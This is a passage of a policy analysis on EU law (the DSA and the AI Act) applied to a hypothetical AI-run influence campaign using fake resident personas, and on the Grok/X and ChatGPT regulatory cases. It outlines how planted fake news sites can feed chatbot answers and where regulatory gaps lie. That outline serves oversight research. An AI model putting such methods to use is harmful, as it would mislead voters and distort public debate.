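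| Opening accounts | Very large platforms must assess and reduce inauthentic use, from four months after designation | Nothing specific | Smaller platforms need no assessment |
| Posting | All platforms must handle notices of illegal content (since February 2024) | The contractor must disclose deepfakes (since August 2026) | Lawful opinions from invented people |
| Recommendation | Very large platforms must assess their recommender systems | Risk duties if the recommender uses one of the most capable models, but with a presumption of compliance | Smaller platforms need not look for fake engagement |
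| Repetition by news sites and chatbots | Very large search engines must assess risks, ChatGPT from January 2027 | Chatbot providers must mark output and tell people they are talking to a machine (since August 2026) | News sites' own articles, and chatbots without a designation |

### From the office to the feed

The DSA does not apply while the contractor is drafting, because his computer is not an intermediary. The AI Act's heavier duties bind the developer only if the model is among the most capable, and even then cover only risks "specific to" the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, conclude reluctantly that "specific to" refers to risks that advanced models make significantly worse. On this reading, ordinary fake residents fall outside the definition, however much harm they do, because a small model can write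 their complaints.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, a condition that fits a referendum poorly. Hacker and colleagues would interpret "market" broadly enough to include fundamental rights, though they concede that the wording is not conclusive. They want lawmakers to drop both conditions. They accept that there may be practical reasons to limit the heaviest duties to a few developers, such as sparing small firms the cost, but they object to a definition that implies other models cannot cause systemic harm.

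The contractor built his own software around a downloaded model, which probably makes him the provider of a new AI system. He, rather than a chatbot company, would then have to mark the residents' posts.

The platform's risk duties matter once he opens the accounts. The European Commission's provisional findings against Meta of 3 December 2026 give some idea of what these duties require when fake accounts are automated. The Commission criticised Meta for failing to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that posted scam adverts in bulk, often automatically. It also found the risk largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments. Its suggested remedies include verifying advertisers and exchanging warning signs with banks.

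The Commission could make a similar argument about 400 fake residents, but that argument would be harder to win. Scam adverts are illegal, and their victims can show what they lost. An advertiser is also a paying customer whose identity the platform can check, whereas the contractor needs only free accounts.

Once the residents start posting, the notice procedure may cover the forged memo but not their opinions. The recommender system determines whether strangers see those opinions. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender to cover a recent switch to a model based on Grok, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. A general-purpose model that selects which posts people see can fall under both the DSA and the AI Act.

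### When a platform contains a model

If a very large platform builds a general-purpose model into its service, Recital 118 in the AI Act's preamble presumes that the platform's risk management under the DSA also fulfils the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless significant risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified in such models". The Commission's proposal for the law that amended the AI Act in 2026 went further. According to Hacker and colleagues, it reserved up-front investigations of these combinations of platform and model for the Commission's DSA team.

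This spares companies from assessing one product twice, which is sensible if the DSA assessment covers the model properly. But the recital does not specify who should identify the risks that the DSA leaves out. The company is in the best position to find them, though it has a reason not to, because it could lose the presumption if it does.

The two assessments also have different starting points. A DSA assessment starts from harms such as damage to elections, while one under the AI Act's Code of Practice starts from what a model can do. A platform could therefore discuss disinformation at length in its DSA assessment without testing whether its model can run 400 personas unaided. Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, says it is uncertain how the two regimes will work together, partly because they frame systemic risk differently. The Code is a partial safeguard for Grok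 because xAI, which develops the model, signed the chapter that requires tests for harmful manipulation.

Hacker and colleagues are more concerned about risks that come from combining the model with the platform. A chatbot's mistake may affect one person, but it can reach millions if a recommender promotes it. They want companies to examine how the model and the platform change each other's risks, and whether the two together create new ones. In the wind-power case, a voter might tag Grok's account under the forged memo and ask whether it is genuine. If Grok wrongly confirms it, everyone who reads the thread sees an apparently neutral endorsement. Assessing the model and the recommender separately would miss this risk, because the model test would not measure the audience and the recommender review would not catch the error.

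### Grok on X

Grok shows how easily both assessments can leave out a model. xAI bought X in March 2025. X users can tag the @grok account under posts, chat with Grok privately in a tab and publish what it makes. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. At least 23,000 sexual images of children spread on X, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

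On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation also covers whether X sent the Commission a separate risk report before it launched the features. If X did not, the breach should be much easier to prove than a failure to protect an election, because it depends only on whether the report exists.

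Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. X had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". (X's 2026 report does acknowledge that AI features make fake sexual images easier to produce.)

Article 34 of the DSA covers a platform's service and its "related systems". The DSA doesn't define that term, and X's defence could depend on what it means. Yaşar argues that Grok may well be a related system, because users reach it inside X and because X and xAI have combined their data, models and staff. If so, X would have to add safeguards to the chatbot and the model as well as to the feed. Vergnolle, who examined the corporate and technical links, concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system. The separate Grok app and website are a harder case, since Grok has no designation of its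 own.

The Commission had not decided the case by early December. Vergnolle argues that if it cannot enforce the DSA over child abuse images, which are clearly illegal, it will struggle with disinformation. The warning is fair, but ten months is not yet slow compared with the Commission's finished cases, which took a median of 22 months.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT is a separate service, so it needed its own designation. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" that answers prompts and can also search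 the web.

The number of people using ChatGPT's search features is far above the threshold. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) gives an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a figure of 185.6 million a year later, an increase of 54%.

From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, hire an independent auditor, give researchers access to data and publish an archive of the adverts it shows. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. This is probably the most useful part for countering influence operations, because the choice of sources determines whether ChatGPT can base an answer on a fake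 regional newspaper.

It is less clear whether the duties cover conversations that involve no search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, but it may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, so coverage could be uncertain for more than half of its answers.

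Vermeulen and Lemoine see two ways to bring the answers ChatGPT gives without a web search under the DSA. The chat function could count as a related system of the search engine, as Yaşar argues about Grok. Otherwise, the Commission could examine the model because its design affects the quality of search results. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT works like a search engine even offline, because it answers the same questions from information it learned in training. Their reading would make the DSA more consistent for users, who may not notice whether an answer involved a search. But it stretches the legal definition, which requires a service to let people search, in principle, all websites. Joan Barata, a legal expert quoted in Tech Policy Press's *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, objected before the designation that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search.

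This stems from a dispute over whether the DSA suits generated text at all. As EU DisinfoLab explains, the law distinguishes between services that host users' content and those that create their own. A host is not liable for illegal posts it doesn't know about, because someone else wrote them, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. Stan points out that by calling ChatGPT a platform, the Commission would have implied that the model's output was third-party material, and OpenAI could have claimed a host's protection.

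Lorente and Gardhouse classify ChatGPT as a host because users store prompts and custom chatbots with OpenAI. They want OpenAI to assess its platform-like features too. Storing users' prompts and chatbots does not necessarily make ChatGPT's answers users' content, so a court could accept the classification and still hold OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT writes.

For the wind-power campaign, liability matters less than the risk duties. A misleading summary of a lawful argument about turbines is unlikely to be illegal, whoever wrote it, but it can still affect civic discourse, and OpenAI will have to assess that effect.

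### Answers that post removal cannot change

Even if the social network deletes all 400 accounts and every link to the memo, the article remains on the imitation newspaper's website. A chatbot that searches the web can find and summarise it for a voter who has never used the network. Real newspapers can also repeat the story. The DSA does not cover the articles a newspaper publishes on its own website, and the AI Act exempts edited text from its labelling duty.

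In NewsGuard's test, Claude repeated some false pro-Kremlin claims and cited Russian state-affiliated media for them, which indicates that this route works. A developer could exclude those well-known sources, but no exclusion list would include a newspaper that the contractor invented three months ago.

Readers may also be less likely to spot the fake. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research in which Google users who saw an AI summary were about half as likely to click on a link to another website. Someone who reads only the summary doesn't see the newspaper's odd web address or its empty sports section.

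Chatbots also give false answers when no one is using them for propaganda. Hacker and colleagues cite error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, and of 17% and 33% for two companies' specialist legal tools. These tests used older models and did not cover elections, so they cannot show how often current chatbots get a polling date wrong. Error rates generally fall as models improve, so it is difficult to classify such errors legally as a risk specific to the most advanced models. The DSA covers false answers about candidates or voting procedures, but only if the chatbot is part of a designated service. A general chatbot without a designation can therefore misinform voters without clearly falling under either set of systemic-risk duties.

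Takedown is a poor remedy here. OpenAI has a form for reporting illegal content, but an Article 16 notice must give the content's exact location, and a chatbot may write a new answer for each person who asks. Correcting one conversation doesn't change the source the chatbot uses, so it may repeat the falsehood to the next voter in different words. To prevent this, the developer has to change how the chatbot chooses its sources, or the host of the fake newspaper has to take the site down.

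Outsiders will at least find it easier to investigate, because the designation extends the DSA's rules on researchers' access to data to OpenAI, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain. Conversations with the chatbot are private, so many researchers would still have to put test questions to it themselves to see what it tells voters.

### Small platforms, private chats and foreign offices

Amazon challenged the special regime for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Peers, the EU's General Court rejected its argument about unequal treatment, reasoning that larger companies pose bigger risks. Amazon has appealed.

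The court's reasoning makes sense for the EU as a whole but less so for a national vote. Ireland, Hungary and the Netherlands together have only about 33 million inhabitants. A social network used by everyone in all three would still fall below the threshold, even if it dominated political debate in each of them. The contractor could reach most of the voters in his referendum through such a network, and the network would have no duty to assess how fake residents might exploit its recommender.

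Without a threshold, many small companies would need a yearly outside audit they could not afford, and the Commission would have to supervise far more than 28 services. But a fixed EU-wide threshold gives people running manipulation campaigns another reason to move to platforms with fewer safeguards, as Meta says several have done.

Private messaging is another gap, because the DSA's platform rules cover services that spread users' content to the public. They can apply to a public channel but not to a private chat between neighbours. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. In the wind-power case, a fake resident could post the memo in a village chat group without using the platform's public feed. Extending the platform rules to private groups would mean inspecting private conversations, a serious intrusion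 for the sake of finding a forged memo. But the organisers of the Romanian campaign used Telegram to send volunteers material, which the volunteers then posted on TikTok. In such cases, the platform can still look for coordination among the public posts.

Having an office abroad does not exempt the contractor from the AI Act. But to fine him for breaking the ban on manipulative systems, a national authority would have to identify him and then collect the money in a country whose government may approve of his work.
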